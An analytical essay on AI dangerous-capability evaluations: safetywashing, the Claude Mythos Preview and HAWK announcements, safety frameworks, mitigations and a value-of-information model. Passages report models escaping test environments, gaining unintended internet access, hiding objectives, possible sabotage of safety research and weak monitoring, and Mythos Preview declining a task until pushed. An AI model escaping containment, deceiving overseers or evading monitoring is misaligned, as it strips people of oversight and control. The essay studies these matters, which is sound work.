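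The sign of the correlation between weapons knowledge and general capability depends on the scoring. Ren and colleagues counted each correct answer about pathogens or hacking against the model. They concluded that nobody could use these benchmarks for safetywashing, since a more capable model gets a worse safety score. But in a dangerous capability evaluation, testers usually report how much the model can do. Scored this way, knowledge of biological weapons has a correlation of +87.5% with general capability, which is higher than the figure for MT-Bench, a benchmark used to compare chatbots. When a developer announces a record score on such a test, readers can therefore infer that the model is more dangerous and, almost as reliably, that it is more capable in general.

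There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B, and many came from the same few families, so the 26 models are not independent pieces of evidence. Multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics are also far simpler than a long hacking exercise. Ren and colleagues advise remeasuring the correlations as training methods change.

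A correlation across models also doesn't show that a benchmark is useless for safety. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models, but researchers can still use it to compare two techniques on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that it helps much in practice, because people ignore a benchmark's intended use once it becomes popular. They cite a bias test that included one set of questions only for comparison, and say Google DeepMind reported the result on those questions as a safety measure.

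### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could secure their own systems first. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

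The evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous was also evidence of its quality. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic described the model as its most capable yet for coding and said its hacking skill resulted directly from that broader ability. Anyone who believed the warning therefore had reason to believe that Anthropic's coding assistant was the best available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the system card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not offering commercially.

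Sceptics noticed the double effect at once. The blogger rodtrent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, compared announcements of this kind to catnip for the technology press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the launch "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He likened it to telling people that you have built a bomb, then offering them a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor, so Altman had good reason to play down a rival's success. He also suggested, and this deserves more attention, that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few.

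Several people with no stake in Anthropic accepted the warning. Alex Stamos, who used to lead security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". Platformer's columnist raised the question of hype and disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The independent developer Willison (2026) also supported the project in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

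What Anthropic gave up is better evidence of its motives than anyone's statements. A company that only wanted attention could have announced the danger and sold the model to everybody. Keeping it from most customers presumably cost Anthropic revenue, though how much is hard to know. Anthropic's prices for Glasswing participants were $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The $100 million in credits was valued at prices Anthropic set itself, and giving large companies free use of a new product is also a normal way to win them as customers.

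The restriction did last beyond the launch. On 1 September Anthropic put an upgraded model, Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale at $10 and $50 per million tokens, but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It would be strange for a company to turn away buyers for five months just for publicity. But reserving the top model can also make the one on general sale look more attractive, so the restriction could be both sincere and good marketing.

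### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's next big security announcement was easier to check. On 28 July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, built it to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard.

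The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether one could be found. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. Short keys were much of HAWK's appeal, but it would now need keys twice as long to be as secure as before.

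The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about organising the project. A government would read that as a warning about who might do the same with a similar model, while a company with a research problem of its own would read it as a description of the product. The $100,000 is an estimate of what the work would cost at the prices Anthropic charges for access, so the company could also use it as a rough guide to what it would pay.

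Anthropic also announced an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the attack applies to a version with only 7. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still requires the attacker to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of their own choosing, which no one could do. This result required some elicitation, because Mythos Preview at first declined the task as hopeless and a researcher had to keep urging it to look for something new. The model needed about a week to work out the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

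Neither finding affects any system in use, and Anthropic said so. The company also said the model's work was at the level of top experts, and mentioned in the same post that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. The conjecture has no bearing on security, so mentioning it is hard to explain as a warning.

But the central claim was true. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, initially found no independent reproduction of the attack. Later on 29 July, HAWK's designers confirmed that it worked and withdrew their scheme from NIST's process. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the result as a sign of both what AI can contribute and how hard lasting security is to design.

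Alongside the announcement, Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin released CryptanalysisBench, a public collection of ciphers for testing how well language models break codes. A program can easily grade many attacks on ciphers by picking a secret key, running the attack and checking whether it recovers the key. That could make the benchmark a training target, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, but skill at breaking ciphers is much closer to a dangerous capability than skill at fixing Python libraries.

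### Time horizons at product launches

Outside evaluators can supply publicity too. METR is best known for its time horizons. It usually reports them at a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. METR used the estimate to argue that GPT-5 was unlikely to automate AI research or escape human control. OpenAI included METR's assessment in the system card.

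In that setting a short horizon is reassuring, because the model can't yet do much unsupervised. But GPT-5's horizon was also the longest METR had measured, and a buyer who wants an assistant for long projects would see it as a recommendation, made more credible by coming from a non-profit. METR can't do much about this, because if it published only whether a model was safe enough, outsiders couldn't check its reasoning or see how quickly the safety margin was shrinking.

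### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. On the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company presents its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of its board.

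In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. These passages are poor evidence of marketing, because US law requires a company to disclose the serious risks it knows of, and shareholders can sue if it leaves them out.

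Anthropic also treats its views on safety as a commercial risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company says these views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had already faced such backlash in February, when President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, the company warns that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

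With businesses, the effect seems to be the opposite. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want to buy, because businesses value trust and reliability. Selling trust is different from using a danger finding to advertise a model's power. The Mythos launch did both, with hacking results that showed customers the model was powerful and a restricted release that suggested its maker was careful.

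In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains that Anthropic's filing for investors plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so as to look like a normal company with an unusual mission. If Anthropic used danger mainly to raise money, it would presumably have emphasized it in that document. Mowshowitz is only one critic, and lawyers no doubt shaped the text, but his reading suggests that talk of catastrophe appeals less to investors than the charge of fear-based marketing assumes.

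### The cost of silence

Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models of similar ability to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Stamos estimated that freely downloadable models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. On either estimate, saying nothing about Mythos Preview would have done little to delay the threat, and banks, hospitals and software makers would have lost that time to prepare.

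If Anthropic had stayed silent, it would also have kept an alarming amount of knowledge to itself. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that the company now held powerful, undisclosed ways to break into almost every well-known piece of software, and officials can't oversee something they don't know about. Anthropic says it briefed senior US officials before the launch, including the government's cybersecurity agency and its AI testing centre, but Platformer could not find out whether the government had accepted Anthropic's offer of help with evaluating the model. When officials are slow to respond to a private briefing, a public announcement may get their attention.

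The case of HAWK is even stronger because NIST had not finished its selection. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, NIST might have adopted a signature scheme that Anthropic already knew was weak, and banks and governments might have spent years installing it.

A developer can, however, warn people without advertising to them. Anthropic sent the attack on HAWK to its designers in June and shared advance copies with US government and industry partners, so the people who most needed the details had them weeks before the press did. Publication in July let other cryptographers check the proof and start testing their own designs with AI. The comparison with human experts and the news about the Jacobian conjecture helped neither the early recipients nor the other cryptographers.

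Publishing less would also be risky. If developers released danger findings only when they were unremarkable, or only to governments, the public would have to take a company's word for how dangerous its models were. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that published results could speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities, and this still applies, since a striking result shows competitors what is possible. But competitors were already pursuing the same general improvements that had produced Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and the people who maintain vulnerable software needed the announcement more than competitors did.

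## Whether test results lead to safeguards

Under a safety framework, a developer promises to act on its test results. It sets a capability threshold, tests a new model and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If so, it adds mitigations and tests them before deciding whether to release the model. One weak step can leave a released model with little protection, even if the developer does the other steps well.

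### Where the process can break down

The threshold itself can be a problem. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets one threshold for models that could automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled pace would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

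Even with such a careful definition, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is more open to interpretation, because it depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

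Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the new research threshold but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. He expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act anyway if an obviously risky model stays below it. That may often produce sensible decisions, but it defeats the purpose of agreeing on a response before there is pressure to release a model.

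Tests can also come too late. Barnett and Thiergart point out that frameworks rely on a model showing weaker, precursor abilities before it shows dangerous ones. Tests will give no warning if the dangerous abilities appear at the same time as the weaker ones, or if they appear before the next scheduled test. A test just before release may also be too late for a model that could do harm during training or while staff use it internally.

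Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If the company concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime.

In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) criticised the company for rating the underlying model a "medium" risk and promising to provide the details later. OpenAI published the system card about three weeks after the launch. In such cases, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company tested the model late or only published the results late.

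At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about the results and inform the board afterwards. A risk report needs approval from the board and from the trust that can appoint most of the board's members only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold.

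The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also run the company that would bear the cost of safeguards. Outsiders may interpret the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

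Mitigations also need to be tested repeatedly. According to a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, and it now considers the risk worse than it had previously thought. Someone who read only the original test results would have thought the safeguard was working the whole time.

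### Results from before and after mitigations

Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much harm somebody could do by getting around them or stealing the model, while testing it with the safeguards on shows how well they work. Bowen and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI want developers to publish both results, and they tried out the idea on four models from 2024.

The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

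| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The knowledge and compliance figures together show that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, and that o1 was reasonably safe to offer through OpenAI's own service but would be dangerous if stolen. On knowledge alone, o1 would look as worrying as GPT-4o, and on compliance alone it would look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The cut-offs behind these conclusions, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

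Few developers published both figures at the time. A longer paper by the same team, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they still refused, and gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google reported results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying it had not detected meaningful uplift, and didn't specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

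Reporting has improved since then, at least at Anthropic. Its policy now requires it to describe the test results and the effectiveness of the mitigations for each model in a risk report. Readers need to compare the two to see whether a mitigation achieved anything.

### When protection followed testing

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it had. According to Anthropic's safety roadmap, the main protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users, and security measures that make the model harder to steal. Red teams and bug bounties, which reward outsiders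 for finding jailbreaks, keep testing the classifiers.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards its framework requires at that level. These included refusal training, classifiers that run all the time, and a second model that checks suspicious conversations.

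Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that their models had crossed the threshold, not because a test showed that they had. This is the right way to use a test that can only give a lower bound on ability. But it makes the promise harder to check, because an outsider can't compare "we could not rule it out" with a threshold the way they could compare a score.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A private company can't easily test for nuclear risks alone, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then used that work to give Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.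 They had kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it in August 2025. To test it without exchanging secrets or users' data, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

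Those figures are good, but the test was much easier than real use. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, whereas hardly any real conversations are. The lack of false alarms also means less if few of the prompts were benign. With 300 prompts in total, about 81 would have been benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of benign prompts would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them.

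The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. It flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which Anthropic recognised as harmless only after a second system had reviewed groups of flagged conversations together. In an unplanned test, it also caught deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude without knowing the classifier was running.

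By 2026 test results were also affecting who could use which models. Besides restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a later model in two forms because of its capabilities. Claude Mythos 5 is for approved users. Claude Fable 5 is for everyone else and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its earlier framework, which committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. This meant pausing if it could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that framework with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

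Anthropic explains the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility.

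The argument has some force, because a pause by one company might do little to slow the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop because of a test result. The old promise was also most useful in the situation Anthropic describes, when a company with a worrying result is under commercial pressure to continue. Anthropic says it never faced that choice before it dropped the promise, so we don't know whether it would have kept its word.

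Anthropic has kept some of the commitment and still says it will maintain ASL-3 protections or better, regardless of what competitors do. If it has a model that crosses the AI research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay development and release until there is a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

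For much of the rest, Anthropic now sets public goals, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments, and grades itself on them. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for the first phase of some experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted the same people to work on more pressing security improvements. That may well have been the safer choice, but it shows how easily Anthropic can change a goal of this kind.

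### A low risk for the wrong reason

A developer may say that risk is low because its safeguards work or because the model cannot do much harm. These two reasons have very different implications for the next model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this question for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section they reviewed covers the risk that a model could deliberately sabotage important work, for instance by corrupting safety research inside Anthropic.

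Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

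If METR is right, a more capable model could remove the main reason for calling the risk low, and Anthropic might not notice. Mowshowitz also doubts that it would, because Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and the company found out only when the OpenAI break-in prompted it to search its old records.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions at Anthropic's request. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving outsiders an unredacted report that they could criticise in public.

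An outside review can change a developer's reports more easily than its practices. METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February report to reflect changes it expected the company to make to the text. Revising a poor argument is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model safer.

### Thousands of flaws, few recorded repairs

The people who have to fix a software flaw often work outside the organization that found it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its models to search popular open-source programs for security flaws as part of Project Glasswing. It reports the flaws to the people who maintain each program and keeps a public ledger of what has happened to each flaw.

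*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger as of 2 November, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

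VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings, which is less fair because most of those are candidates that no human has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had looked at 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The other 31,590 had no confirmed report for anyone to act on.

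Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the company's explanation, which is that its models find possible flaws much faster than people can check them. In response, Anthropic offers a free scanning service that projects can choose to join. VulnCheck objects that this passes the checking on to maintainers. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, saying they did not describe real vulnerabilities. This is a small sample from one project, and maintainers may define a vulnerability more strictly than Anthropic's reviewers do, but the 56% rejection rate is far above the roughly 6% that the reviewers found.

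The ledger probably understates the repairs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure from Anthropic of 629 findings confirmed as patched, out of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, which would be about 12%. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's data and found only part of it justified. Cornelißen also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

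Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many may be minor, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 629, but Anthropic can assign its engineers to its own systems and not to 680 projects run by other people, some of them volunteers. It plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for the most serious flaws in January 2027, which may make maintainers act faster but won't give them more people to do the work.

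### Did the tests cause the safeguards?

A developer that adds a safeguard after a test might have added it anyway. Developers also respond to laws, customers, competitors and embarrassing incidents, and they have good reason to present any new safeguard as the product of careful testing.

The nuclear classifier has the clearest link to a test, because what the NNSA learned from red-teaming went into the list that Anthropic used to build it. Without that work, Anthropic might still have built a nuclear filter, but it would have been a different one. The public can't see how dangerous the red team found Claude to be, and so can't tell whether a reassuring result would have led to the same classifier.

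Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called ASL-3, than Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model it released the same day. Laws and customers were the same for both, so the protections very likely differed because of Anthropic's assessment of what each model could do. But that assessment had more influence on which model got the protections than on whether they were built. Anthropic had published research on its classifiers months earlier, and in its roadmap it credits the framework with acting as a "forcing function" for ASL-3. Staff built the protections because they expected a model to need them. OpenAI had likewise warned in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level in biology.

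In the October exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". In the same sentence, he mentions that the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Either the trial results or these attempts could be reason enough for the safeguards. Amodei was also answering a critic with a list of sacrifices his company had made for safety, so he had an incentive to describe its motives favourably.

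Some of the largest changes followed accidents. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Several of those incidents happened during capability tests, but people were alarmed by the models' escape from the test environment, not by a test score. Without hacking tests, a developer would have had no such accident and perhaps no slowdown, so it is awkward to credit the testing.

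The record is also incomplete, so it could overstate or understate how often test results lead to safeguards. Developers announce the safeguards they add but seldom mention worrying results they chose to accept. They may also withhold a model without saying why. Anthropic's August report describes Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company will use only internally. Mowshowitz suggests several possible explanations, including that the model is too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release. Outsiders cannot tell whether danger was the reason, but if it was, testing may have led to the strongest mitigation, withholding the model.

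Readers could more easily judge whether test results lead to safeguards if developers said before a test which result would trigger which measure, then published the result and the date of their decision. A law or a big customer might still be the real reason for a safeguard, but readers could easily spot a developer that ignored its own trigger. Anthropic's present policy makes this difficult because the company has chosen not to fix in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That choice is reasonable, since particular tests quickly become too easy for new models, but it means Anthropic can always say it followed its policy, and readers will struggle to prove otherwise.

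## Whether measurement without mitigation should count as safety spending

A developer could test a model, find a dangerous ability and release the model exactly as planned. A test makes nobody safer unless its result leads someone to act differently, so there is a good case for not counting this one as safety spending, even if it was careful, expensive and run entirely by a safety team.

### What a test is worth

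Decision theory makes this argument precise. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by choosing after seeing a result than by choosing without it. If *a* is an action, *r* a test result and *u* the payoff, the value of a test is

*V* = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *r*] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)]

The first term is the expected payoff from taking the best action after each result, averaged over all the results. The second is the expected payoff from the best action chosen without the test. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and *V* is zero.

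A hypothetical model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it earns $10 million, and if it is dangerous, it does $200 million worth of harm. Safeguards cost $4 million and cut that harm to $20 million.

| | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if it is dangerous | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 10 | −190 | 6 |
| Release with safeguards | 6 | −14 | 5.6 |

Without a test, the best choice is to release the model unchanged, for an expected payoff of 6. A perfect test lets the developer add safeguards only when the model needs them, which raises the expected payoff to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−14) = 9.52, so the test is worth 3.52. (If the developer could also withhold a dangerous model, for a payoff of 0, the test would be worth 3.8.) Real tests make mistakes, and one that caught half of all dangerous models and wrongly flagged a tenth of the safe ones would be worth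 about 1.37.

Now suppose the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the test showed. It can expect 6 with or without the test, so the test is worth 0 to that decision. A developer might behave this way because most of the harm would fall on other people. In this example, it would ignore even a perfect test if it expected to bear less than about 2.2% of the harm, because the safeguards would then save it less than they cost.

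In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a similar result for companies that monitor an AI agent already in use. If a company can't adjust its repairs to what it finds, because it has no engineers to spare or has fixed the schedule in advance, evaluation has no value however many sessions it covers. They conclude that the budgets for evaluation and repair "cannot be judged separately".

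In their own case, measurement was more frequent than mitigation. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. The company changed the agent's behaviour in production only three times, with more than three months between the first change and the second. Engineers may have been preparing repairs in the meantime, and complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. But the company had no unevaluated agent for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluations.

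### When somebody else can act

The example has only one decision-maker. If a government could order safeguards, a test that the developer ignored might still be worth 3.52, because the government could use the result to decide when to step in. Sometimes only an outsider can act on a result. When Anthropic's model found a weakness in the HAWK signature scheme, Anthropic had nothing of its own to repair, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme because of the finding.

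Barnett and Thiergart also say that evaluations can give early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate, and that they give governments shared reference points in arguments about regulation. They classify these as applications that don't directly mitigate catastrophic risks, which seems fair, since a warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

Test results also have to arrive in time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing as an early-warning system for companies and governments whose policies depend on whether AI has crossed a threshold of danger. In the model, testing can fail by giving a biased estimate of the danger or by detecting too late that a system has crossed the threshold. Even prompt testing gives no warning to a government that never sees the results.

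So if the results stay private, this reply holds only when the developer itself acts, and then it isn't needed. But there are options between secrecy and full publication. Bowen and colleagues want developers to disclose at least whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance, and to let government institutes test versions without safeguards. A yes or no would tell an attacker little, but it could be enough to trigger a legal requirement. It would not help a hospital decide which of its computers to protect first.

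Publication may not be enough either. Anthropic reported thousands of software flaws to the people who maintain the programs, but its ledger shows few repairs. The formula also doesn't guarantee that published results do more good than harm. It shows only that a decision-maker who is free to ignore information can't expect to do worse by having it. Attackers read published results too, and a rival may try to match a frightening score.

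### Better methods for later models

A test that changes nothing today may make later tests better. By Phuong's own account, Google DeepMind's 2024 tests were too easy for a pass to justify drastic action, but someone had to build easy tests before anyone could build harder ones. In the invented example, suppose practice on this model lets the developer catch 80% instead of 50% of dangerous models in the next generation, with no false alarms. If the next model has the same odds and payoffs, the practice is worth 0.3 × 3.52, or about 1.06.

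A company can also learn from repeated testing how to read its own scores. Two of the reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches of interviews. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores stopped improving. After correcting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. A manager who trusted the raw scores might have looked for a fault in the agent, when the scores had stalled because of the change in reviewer.

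Secrecy matters less here, because a developer can learn from results it never publishes. But practice improves safety only if a better test could change a later decision. The benefit also shrinks with repetition, since a team learns much less from its twentieth run of a hacking test than from its first, even when the model is new. And some of what the team learns will be about elicitation, which a product team can also use.

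### What a clean result is worth

With a 2% chance of danger, a perfect test comes back clean 98% of the time, and the developer then does what it would have done anyway. The test can still be worth its price, because the developer has to pay before knowing the result, and the value of 3.52 already takes the clean results into account. A developer that tested 30 such models would have a 55% chance of never seeing an alarm. A long record of tests that changed nothing is therefore weak evidence that a developer ignores its tests. Asking what the developer would have done about a bad result is more useful.

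A clean result can also change a decision, but the change doesn't always improve safety. Suppose the chance of danger is 5%. Without a test, the best choice is now to add safeguards, which gives an expected payoff of 5, compared with 0 for releasing the model unchanged. A perfect test raises the expected payoff to 8.8, so it is worth 3.8. That entire gain comes from leaving safeguards off models that turn out to be safe, and the expected harm is 1 with or without the test.

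Suppose an imperfect test catches only 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. It is still worth 2.04 in total, but the developer will now drop the safeguards after every clean result, including the mistaken ones, which raises the expected harm from 1 to 2.8. A test that changes what a developer does and is worth its price may therefore leave the public in more danger than before.

No test can show that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart make the more modest suggestion that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which a developer has to act. A test that finds no dangerous capability also does not show whether the safeguards would hold for a more advanced model.

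Clean results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the interview agent's reliability was as large as the biggest difference they saw after a logged change. The estimate is imprecise, and a model whose files never change won't drift in the same way. But its test results still go out of date, because new tools and prompts can bring out abilities that the original testers missed.

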